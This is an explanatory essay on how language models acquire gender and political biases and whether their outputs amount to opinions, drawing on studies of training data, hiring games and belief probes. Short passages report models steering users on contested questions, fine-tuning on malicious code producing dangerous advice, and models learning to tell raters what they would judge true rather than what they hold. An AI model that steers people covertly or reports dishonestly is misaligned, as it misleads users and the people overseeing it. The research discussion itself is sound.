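# Bias and Opinion in Language Model Outputs, and the Fairness Metrics and Moral Frameworks That Apply

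## How a language model comes to favour one group or one side

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to write their answers, and people use them for letters, news summaries, judgements on job applicants and advice. In any of these uses, the text can differ for women and men or for different religions, and it can favour one side of a political dispute when nobody asked for that. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers study these differences as questions of bias and fairness. They disagree about which differences are faults, how to measure them, and whether text that favours one side shows that the model holds an opinion.

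Suppose a young married couple, Julia and Ben, plan to run a workshop on weddings and another on management, and a user asks a model who should lead each one. The user gives no reason to prefer either person for either subject, but the model assigns the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this tendency in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

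In the other case, the model favours one side of a dispute. A user who leans towards cancelling student debt asks for help deciding whether governments should do it. The reply dwells on objections to the user's view, while a user who leans against cancelling gets far fewer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put contested questions of this sort to six models and found that some steered their users much more than others.

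### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any passage, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The nurse picked up the chart, and then", a model might give "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

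P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of symbols that approximates the distribution of some real language. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the passage, computes a new distribution, and repeats.

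In the workshop case, the model's preference depends on the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "Julia" and "Ben" after "The wedding workshop should go to". In the advice case, the lean also comes from token probabilities, but it is harder to locate because it can build up over many small choices of what to mention and in which order.

### What pretraining takes from the corpus

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a corpus, a body of trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss is −log p. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of stored numbers, to lower the average loss.

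A language model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose "she" follows a certain kind of sentence nine times in ten, and "he" follows it once in ten. The average loss is 0.69 if the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and 0.33, the lowest possible, if it gives "she" 0.9 and "he" 0.1.

Resnik illustrates the consequence with the word "nurse". In America today, nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They also tend to wear blue on the job, a regularity that nobody minds using. They are likely to wear a dress to a formal party, but many people would object if a guest assumed that the woman in the dress must be the nurse and the man in the suit could not be, even if the odds favour the guess. Pretraining cannot distinguish these three facts, because they all reach the model as frequencies of words near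 other words. In each case the model learns an association, a tendency to produce two things together.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo, a language model whose makers publish its training data. In sentences from a sample of that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. When the base model, meaning the model after pretraining alone, continued neutral openings about a typical day in each occupation, women appeared even less often than in the training data.

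In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the corpora of three model families and labelled the documents with automatic classifiers. The great majority had no political lean. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining corpora. Across eight policy issues, the balance of support and opposition in the documents correlated closely with the models' answers (0.88 on average). Eight is a small number of issues, and Ceron and colleagues note that a correlation cannot show that changing the documents would change the answers.

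The review *AI biases as asymmetries* lists the familiar imbalances of web text, such as too much of some languages and cultures, but it also points out that a language model needs asymmetries to work. The model learns which words go together from how often they do, and without those differences in frequency it could not write a sentence.

### Post-training, and the people behind it

A base model continues text and does little else. Asked a question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps:

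- In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of a request and a good answer, still by next-token prediction.
- In preference optimization, people compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Another model can do the comparing, often with written principles from the developer to guide it.

Some models then go through a further round on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems.

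*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists the people whose views can enter a model: the people who wrote the blogs and comments in the corpus, the crowd workers who give feedback, and the developers who make the high-level decisions about data and training. A developer's decision can be an explicit instruction to raters to mark down any answer that takes sides on abortion, or a choice of dataset that nobody thought of as political.

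*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of fine-tuning data can affect a model's stances. The researchers fine-tuned the same small base model on two popular public datasets and asked it questions about immigration before and after. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly very early in the run. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and solutions, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models trained on WildChat pick up GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take a position, so one company's policy can end up in another company's model through the training examples. Preference optimization on a standard dataset changed the stances much less, because its preferred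 and rejected answers seldom differed in stance.

Post-training can change how often a language model writes about women overall without changing which jobs it most associates with women or men. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares stories written by the base model of a newer version of OLMo with stories written after each stage of post-training. The prompts asked for stories about workers without specifying their gender. The odds that a worker was a woman (the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man) rose to 2.3 times the base model's odds after fine-tuning, 2.8 times after preference optimization and 3.1 times by the end of post-training. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the most likely to be men.

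Gadhia and colleagues also could not find the cause of the rise by counting words. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more words for women than for men, and its mentions of the occupations they studied leaned towards men.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's lean comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small models. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B, and measured the probabilities of those two tokens. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China after pretraining. After post-training, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and no other model ended up favouring China so clearly. In six of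 the seven model families, the change was in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found the direction of OLMo's policy stances already present in the base model. The two findings may be compatible, since the studies covered different topics and mostly different models. Bladon and Bent also allow that a base model may have leanings that a choice between A and B doesn't bring out. In practice, a lean in a finished model is not enough to tell which stage of training produced it.

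### From the trained model to an answer

A model's answer depends on its input text as well as on the parameters fixed in training. That input usually includes text the user cannot see, such as a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business that builds on the model, places before the conversation. A news site might use the system prompt to forbid any view on party politics, while a campaign group might use it to tell the model to take a side. The same model would then give different advice on student debt in the two products.

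The user's wording also matters, even in details that should be irrelevant. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave a model from Meta short biographies, changing only the first name in each, and had it name the person's occupation. The model tended to miss that one person was a pastor when the name was strongly feminine, and that another was a dietitian when the name was masculine. The language of the prompt can have an effect too. Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral favoured France when they asked in French and disfavoured it when they asked in English. However, in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the answers A or B, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

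The program then has to choose a token. Choosing at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If z is the raw score the model computes for a token, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. If the model gives "Julia" 60% and "Ben" 40% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 69 to 31 at 0.5 and 88 to 12 at 0.2, and close to zero the answer is Julia every time. A slight preference in the probabilities can therefore look like a fixed rule in the output at a low temperature.

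In practice, sampling settings seem to have a modest effect on gender. Thaler and colleagues tried four settings and many prompts, and setting and prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. Sampling matters more when measuring a model's lean, because a single answer is one draw from a distribution. Thaler and colleagues collected 50 answers for every combination of occupation, prompt and setting.

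Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer. They still work by predicting the next token, but the reasoning becomes part of the text they use to compute the answer, so it can strengthen or weaken a lean. If a model writes that Julia would probably enjoy the wedding workshop, it becomes more likely to answer "Julia". If it writes that the user gave no information about anyone's experience, it becomes more likely to suggest a coin toss or ask the user a question. The reasoning comes from the same model as the answer, and it may not include everything that influenced the answer.

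### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's activations as well as its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as the model processes a passage. Unlike the parameters, they change with every passage.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes text. To test whether the activations contain the gender of the person in a biography, a researcher runs several hundred biographies through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits the classifier to most of them. If the classifier predicts gender in the remaining biographies much more accurately than chance, the activations contain that information. The model may not use it, so researchers also alter the activations along the direction the probe has found and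 check whether the output changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models whose parameters the developer has released.

A reply can be even-handed while the model's activations still separate women from men, or one side of the student-debt question from the other. Whether that separation counts as a lean depends on the definition of "lean".

### Three questions

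Whether the pattern is a bias depends on the standard used. One person might compare the workshop answers with the share of wedding planners who are women, another might compare them with an even split, and a third might hold that the names should make no difference. For the advice on student debt, it isn't obvious what the comparison should be.

The model may have learned only that names like Julia's and talk of weddings occur together, which need not amount to an opinion. The reply on student debt looks more like an opinion, but the same training produced it.

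Judging this favouritism requires choosing a fairness metric and a moral theory. A fairness metric is a formula that compares how decisions or errors fall on different groups, and a moral theory gives a reason to care about that comparison rather than another. Researchers developed most of the metrics for decisions such as who gets a loan, where they can count the applicants and eventually learn who repaid. The example of the couple's workshops has only two names and no such outcome, and the student-debt example has no applicants.

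## What counts as bias in statistics and in morals

In statistics, bias is the gap between what a method of estimation gives on average and the true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ is the estimate, then

Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average estimate over many repetitions of the method. Suppose 80% of a country's nurses are women, and a researcher estimates that share from random samples of 50. One sample might give 74% and another 86%, but the average over many samples is 80%, so the bias is zero. The scatter between samples is variance, and a larger sample reduces it. A larger sample does nothing about bias. If the researcher recruits only on children's wards, where (say) 92% of nurses are women, then asking ten thousand nurses will give an answer very close to 92%, and the bias is 12 points.

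Sampling bias occurs when a method reaches some members of a population more easily than others. Web text has this bias because people who write a great deal online are not a random sample of people. An estimate from a corpus of trillions of tokens can have almost no variance and still be far from the true value for the population.

Measurement bias arises when a researcher reaches the right people but records the wrong information about them. In machine learning, the usual form is label bias, an error in the answers that the program learns to predict. For example, if a company trains a program on managers' ratings of staff, and the managers rate women lower for the same work, the program could predict the ratings perfectly and still underrate women's work.

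Data can also be complete and correct and still lead to an outcome that many people find unjust. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines MatGPT, an admissions program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics. It rejects an applicant named Mary. Suppose the records are accurate, but fewer women had such careers because departments seldom hired them. The program's output may then have no statistical bias as an estimate of past success. The moral objection is that Mary loses her place because of how departments treated other women. More data would only record that treatment more exactly. Deleting gender from the records may not help much either, because other details can stand in for it. Johnson considers this the most persistent source of bias in algorithms, since the engineer's methods look innocent at every step.

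### Bias as departure from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard such as the true population value, and moral bias is deviation from a moral norm. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both professions deviate from the sex ratio of the population. Whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on the right baseline and on how people came to be in or out of the profession.

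They then list five ways in which an algorithm can acquire a bias:

- **Training data.** A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh learns Pittsburgh's driving customs. It has no statistical bias as a model of Pittsburgh, but it does as a model of the United States.
- **Focus.** The algorithm uses information that it ought not to use, such as gender, or leaves out information that would improve its predictions.
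- **Processing.** The algorithm itself deviates from a standard, often by design. Statisticians sometimes prefer a slightly biased estimator because it varies less on small samples.
- **Transfer of context.** Someone takes the American car to Britain, where people drive on the left.
- **Interpretation.** A user takes the output for something it isn't, for example by reading a score for how uncertain a person's identity is as the probability that the person is up to something.

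Language models are exposed to all five, and the last is easy to overlook. When a model gives "Ben" a higher probability than "Julia" after "The management workshop should go to", that probability reflects how text tends to continue. A user who takes it as an estimate of Ben's ability to teach management has misread it, even if the model has learned its corpus well.

Danks and London also point out that statistical and moral standards can conflict. A program that decides who gets healthcare will affect the future population, so its developers might train it on data that show the distribution they want rather than the one that exists. The program would then be statistically biased in order to meet a moral standard. When gender helps predict an outcome but developers should not use it, they have to deviate from either the statistical standard or the moral one.

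In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word to lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of the ball to make it curve. In his account, which Johnson quotes, bias is a "systematic departure" from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so an occasional mistake does not count. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a philosopher who asks ChatGPT for a random description of his work and gets one that exaggerates his importance. The description is misleading, but it could have come from an unbiased process.

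People argue so much about bias because they disagree about what counts as fair. Two people can agree on everything a model wrote about student debt but disagree about whether it was biased, because one thinks a fair reply gives both sides equal space and the other thinks it should follow the evidence, even if that favors one side.

Kelly's definition seems to cover too much. Someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" departs systematically from a norm, but nobody would call that a bias. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of an incompetent basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and applies the mistake equally to both teams. Kelly accepts that his account departs from ordinary usage at the margins, and says he wants to capture the theoretically important notion rather than every use of the word. He also observes that many biases break a more specific norm,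 treating like cases alike. The referee follows that norm, which may be why he doesn't seem biased.

Johnson defends a rival account, on which a bias is anything that leads a thinker or a program to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not settle on one interpretation of a shaded image. On her account, every learner needs biases, and a further theory has to distinguish the bad ones. Kelly replies, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), that many typical cases of bias are not best understood in terms of evidence that leaves the answer open. Berker also objects, in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), arguing against recognizing any sense of "bias" that isn't a criticism.

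The choice between these accounts matters less for language models than one might expect, because a person who objects to a model's output has to name the norm it breaks, whichever account is right.

### One model, three standards

In an invented example, 80% of nurses in the real world are women. In the corpus, 90% of the sentences that refer to a nurse as "he" or "she" use "she". When the finished model writes about a nurse whose gender the user has not given, it uses "she" 97% of the time. The model's bias is its average output minus the standard, so it is 7 percentage points if the standard is the corpus, 17 if it is the real world and 47 if it is an even split. The table gives the same calculations for three other hypothetical models.

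| Share of "she" in the output | Against the corpus (90%) | Against the world (80%) | Against an even split (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | +7 | +17 | +47 |
| 90% | 0 | +10 | +40 |
| 80% | −10 | 0 | +30 |
| 50% | −40 | −30 | 0 |

No row has a zero in every column, so no model could satisfy all three standards. Which one matters depends on the use. A linguist studying the corpus would want 90%, a planner who needs a realistic set of invented staff records would want 80%, and the publisher of a children's book about careers might well want 50%. For a letter about one actual nurse, all three are irrelevant. The letter should use that nurse's pronoun, and if the model doesn't have that information, it can write "they" or ask.

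The way the program picks words could explain the 7 percentage points by which the model exceeds its corpus, even if the model learned the 90% exactly. If the program always picks the most likely word, it will pick "she" every time, and 90% becomes 100%. A low temperature has a similar but smaller effect. With only these two words to choose from, a temperature of 0.63 turns 90% into 97%.

Always picking the most likely word gives a model the highest expected accuracy when each guess is scored separately. If the task is to guess the gender of real nurses, 80% of whom are women, a model that always guesses "she" is right 80% of the time. A model that guesses "she" at random 80% of the time matches the real proportion but is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer the first model, even though it is wrong about every man and will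 never write about a male nurse.

### Resnik's argument that harmful bias is inevitable

Researchers found human associations in language programs well before chatbots. A word embedding, an older technique, represents each word as a list of numbers, computed so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Resnik quotes a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who found that some associations in these lists were morally neutral, such as attitudes to insects and flowers. Others were objectionable attitudes to race or gender, and some were accurate, such as which careers have more women.

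Resnik argues that modern language models cannot help learning the objectionable associations along with the rest. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to match the distribution of human text as closely as possible.
2. A close match requires the model to capture much of the structure behind the text, including ideas in the writers' heads.
3. Those ideas include harmful stereotypes.
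4. Nothing in the distribution of text separates harmful patterns from the meanings of words or from harmless regularities, such as nurses wearing blue.
5. Post-training cannot reliably remove the harmful patterns, because it works on the same internal structure and has to leave most of it intact.
6. Harmful bias is therefore inevitable in models built this way.

The first premise is close to a definition of pretraining. Resnik illustrates the second with *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which seldom appear in the same text. Each often appears near the word "outnumbered", and that is enough for a model to connect them. So a developer who deleted every sentence linking women to nursing would still leave many indirect links in place.

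Resnik gives several reasons for the fifth premise. Preference optimization replaces the biases of vast numbers of writers with those of far fewer raters, who follow the developer's instructions. Norms change, sometimes faster than companies release models. The training objective also penalizes moving too far from the original model, because without that penalty the model can drift into gibberish that scores well. The effects of fine-tuning are also hard to predict. Resnik cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write malicious code, and the models then gave dangerous advice about marriage.

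Hiring experiments offer some support for the idea that training can replace one bias with another. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the models in its study rated women and people of colour above White men, the reverse of the traditional pattern. Overcorrection in post-training is one possible explanation, though the researchers do not claim to have shown this.

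The fourth premise seems the weakest. A corpus contains many complaints about stereotypes as well as the stereotypes themselves. If writers often object when a party guest assumes that the woman in the dress is the nurse, then the text contains evidence about which inferences people condemn, and a model could learn from it. Resnik admits that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinction. He replies that a model's ability to describe it is not enough, because a model can give the approved answer to a direct question and still show the bias elsewhere. That is a fair demand for better evidence, but the premise is still a claim about what models learn that researchers would have to test.

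Learning an association is also different from using it harmfully. Resnik himself ties harmful bias to using information that is unacceptable for the purpose. Knowing that most nurses are women is not harmful in that sense, and a model could keep the association without applying it to the guest in the dress. Whether post-training can teach a model to do this is an empirical question, and the results of Gadhia and colleagues are not encouraging. In their work, post-training changed how often women appeared but not which jobs the model most linked to them.

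Resnik also responds to the objection that people are biased too. He replies that engineers can change a model's design, and that societies have long experience of countering human prejudice but very little of countering bias in language models. When asked for evidence of real harm, he concedes that he found hardly any systematic studies outside the laboratory. He also accepts that his conclusion depends on the current practice of training one general-purpose model on a huge and largely unselected body of text. The argument might not apply if developers selected the text carefully or built in a separation between what a word means and what usually goes with it.

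The argument shows that matching text is not enough to determine which patterns a developer should keep, but it does not prove that every model trained this way must treat people badly.

### Biases that were not in the corpus

Resnik's argument concerns biases that models take over from human text. People often go further and say that a model only mirrors its data. This fits some experiments well, such as those in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), where models fine-tuned on partisan American tweets took on the biases of those tweets. But a model that only mirrored its data would have no bias about groups that don't appear in that data.

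Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with a hiring game. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of an invented city with four invented groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Over 40 rounds, it fills vacancies from a list of 20 jobs. In each round, one candidate from each group applies, the model picks one, and it immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Its goal is to maximize successful hires. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

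The jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them, with doctors high on both and janitors low on both. To measure segregation, Wu and colleagues took the share p of a group's hires that went to each class and computed the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it is 0 when every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 2 when each group's hires are all in one class. A group with seven of its ten hires in one class and one in each of the others would score 0.64.

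The human figure below comes from an earlier experiment with the same game, and the model figures are averages over 30 games.

| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
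| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models segregated more than older and smaller ones in every family. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. On standard bias tests, however, newer models usually do better.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that their results come from models associating the name "Tufa" with doctors. The pattern varied between games about as much as it did among people, with the Tufa becoming doctors in one game and janitors in another. And when models filled single vacancies with no history, 400 times for each model and prompt style, the index values were between 0.03 and 0.23, below the 0.25 for random choice.

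The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 0.25 comes from games of 40 hires, where chance alone makes the spread uneven. Over 400 hires, chance would produce only about 0.02. By that standard, some models had a slight initial preference or picked certain groups very rarely. Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly had the highest value, and its pattern varied least between games, so part of its segregation may have existed from the start. For most of the other models, the variation between games is good evidence that the bias formed during play.

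The mechanism does not require prejudice, or even poor reasoning. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, ran the human version of the game with 1,310 participants. They also simulated a decision-maker that starts with no view of any group and learns sensibly from results, and it segregated the groups too. An employer sees how the people it hires perform, but not how the others would have performed. If the first Aima doctor fails, the employer may try a Tufa next, and if the Tufa succeeds, it has little reason to try another Aima. This is sampling bias again, but here the employer's own choices make the sample unrepresentative.

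With a 90% success rate, a run of successes lasts nine hires on average before a failure. Each class of job comes up only about ten times in a game, so one early success can lead an employer to fill most of a class with a single group. Any way of hiring gives 36 successes out of 40 on average, so the segregated city is no worse than a mixed one by the score the models were trying to maximize. The objection to it has to come from a moral standard that the instructions did not include.

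Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce the segregation. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference for three of the four models they tried it on. Asking for fair decisions, or describing the city as one that values diversity, helped only sometimes. By far the most effective change was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the mayor would pay an extra

1 / (1 + n)

points, where n is the number of people from that group whom the model had already hired for that class of job. The first such hire earns a full extra point, the second half a point, and the fourth a quarter. After three Tufa doctors, then, trying an untested group earns 0.75 points more in bonus than hiring another Tufa. Since a successful hire is worth one point, switching pays unless the new group's chance of success looks more than 75 percentage points lower. With the bonus, almost every model segregated less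 than random choice would, and less than people playing for the same bonus. Gemini was the exception.

The bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures, so the result mainly shows that models respond to a concrete objective much more reliably than to a general appeal to fairness. It doesn't show that the underlying tendency has gone. Relevant information about individuals also lowered the index. In a second task, models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

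These results rule out the simplest version of the mirror claim, because no corpus could have taught a model that the Tufa make good doctors in one game and good janitors in the next. The habit of generalizing from a few early cases may still come from training, and people have it too. Models can also imitate published research on bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's preferences. They warn that scientific papers about biases can therefore become self-fulfilling. Some of the models in the hiring game might have seen descriptions of the human experiment during training, but that would not easily explain why they also sorted refugees by ethnicity in a different task.

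The variety bonus reduced the number of successful hires when Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to one class of job. An employer therefore has to judge whether groups really differ before using the bonus, but a model that has stopped selecting some groups can't provide the evidence.

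## What it would take for a model to hold an opinion

An opinion is a stance on a contested question that someone holds across situations and that guides what they say and do. If a user asks a model whether governments should cancel student debt and it answers "no", the answer might or might not express an opinion.

A model's statement about student debt could report a belief about facts. Evidence could in principle settle whether cancelling the debt would raise prices, but whether governments ought to cancel it also depends on what people value. A preference is different from both, since a graduate may want her own loan cancelled while thinking the policy unfair. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) notes that a system that believes banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from a system that has those refusals as its goal.

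To assert something is to put it forward as true, which people can do without believing it. A novelist who writes a speech for an angry student voices a character and asserts nothing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a language model asserts nothing either, because its outputs could have literal meaning only if it had certain kinds of intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Anyone who credits models with beliefs and goals will dispute the claim that they lack these intentions. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't settle whether a model can have an opinion, because people hold many opinions that they never put into words.

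A model's answer can also differ from whatever it internally treats as true. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, so a model could learn to give the answers that raters would judge true instead. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honest reports, even if the feedback is always correct.

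Research on bias has sometimes used "belief" for much less than any of this. Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues (2024), in *FAIRBELIEF*, counted as a belief any prediction that a prompt could draw out of a model. They gave 21 models, most of them now very old, unfinished sentences such as "The girl dreams of being a" and collected the 100 most likely completions of each. They then computed the share of completions that appear in a dictionary of hurtful words:

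HONEST = (number of hurtful completions) / (|T| × K)

where |T| is the number of unfinished sentences and K is the number of completions per sentence. With 10 sentences and 20 completions each, 30 hurtful completions would give a score of 0.15. The models' averages ran from 0.017 to 0.257, and the scores were far higher for sentences about women than for sentences about men.

On this usage, a language model that offers the words "model", "nurse" and "princess" for a hypothetical girl has three beliefs about her. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs reflect the data rather than the model's assessment of what is true or right. Their score measures association reasonably well, but it cannot show whether the model endorses a claim, meaning that it treats the claim as correct and is ready to defend it, act on it and revise it for reasons.

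### Three theories of belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something, and most of their answers fall into three groups. An opinion involves more than a factual belief, but each theory extends to opinions fairly naturally.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to tend to act, and perhaps think, in certain ways across a wide range of circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. A dispositionalist would say a model has an opinion against cancelling student debt if it tended to argue, advise and draft budgets that way. Eric Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief.

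Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whichever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole, assuming it is roughly rational. On this view, the opinion about student debt would have to explain the model's essays, advice and choices together, and explain them better than a rival explanation such as "it agrees with whatever the user seems to think".

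Representationalists identify beliefs with internal states. In Jerry Fodor's account, such a state must have content that can be true or false, and it must cause behaviour in the way common sense expects of beliefs. On this view, two models could give identical answers about student debt while only one held the opinion.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some AI systems have beliefs and desires on nearly all of these theories. Its main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with files for its observations, goals and plans. In Smallville, a simulated town built by other researchers, one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. The agent had the right dispositions, and its conversations would be hard to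 explain without the goal. It even had internal states with content, because its memory consisted of English sentences that affected what it did next.

The case is weaker for a language model by itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that such a model's desires are stable enough for it to count as an agent. So their argument doesn't cover a chatbot that answers one question about student debt, although it comes closer to applying when the same model works through a long task with notes and plans.

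Their standard may also attribute beliefs to things that have none. A novelist might give each character a full set of beliefs and desires and work out, step by step, what each would do. The characters' behaviour would then fit their beliefs as well as the Smallville agent's does, but few people would say the characters believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond with the example of a marionette. Each of its movements is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that particular movement, so the beliefs behind the performance belong to the puppeteer. They suggest that a system has its own beliefs only if its behaviour can be explained without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour.

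A chatbot usually meets this condition, because nobody at the company has thought about the particular reply it gives. It is more like the marionette when a campaign group uses the system prompt to dictate what it argues about student debt.

### Predicting answers from one belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% should accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which here is one third. A model that reports 60% but declines the bet is hard to interpret as having a single belief.

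They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, many of them bets or choices with stated costs. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. If p is the probability that the model says yes to a particular decision, then

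log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where the researchers estimate α and β separately for each prompt, and β has to be positive. A stronger belief can therefore only make "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because, with enough freedom, a single number could encode almost any behaviour.

Estimating z from some of a model's answers helps predict the rest only if the answers are related. For the most capable models, using z to predict the decisions from the likelihood answers, or the reverse, put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet rather than as a list of costs.

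In a blog post on the psychology of language models, Wilder adds that a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behavior by treating it as at least somewhat rational. Wilder's reason is that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything.

This is good evidence that strong models have something that works like a factual belief. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because every case had a correct answer and none required a judgement about values. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

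### Looking for an opinion in the activations

A representationalist would want to find the state itself, and the obvious tool is a probe of the model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a model from Meta. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on unseen scientific statements, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated statements only to between 53 and 60%. The probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences.

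They also trained a probe on the activations without labels, looking for a pattern that makes the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57%, mostly because it had learned to detect negation.

These were early probes, and more varied training data might improve them. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that better probes are likely, but their deeper worry is about the labels. A probe of the first kind learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only sentences that nobody seriously disputes. Among such sentences, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed and socially acceptable to say. Researchers cannot label, to use one of their examples, the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. Opinions concern disputed questions like this one, so a probe that works on the capitals of countries might detect only what people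 usually say about student debt.

Their other doubt is whether the model uses what the probe finds. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but her forecasts are not his beliefs, because he invests on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that does not affect the model's behaviour.

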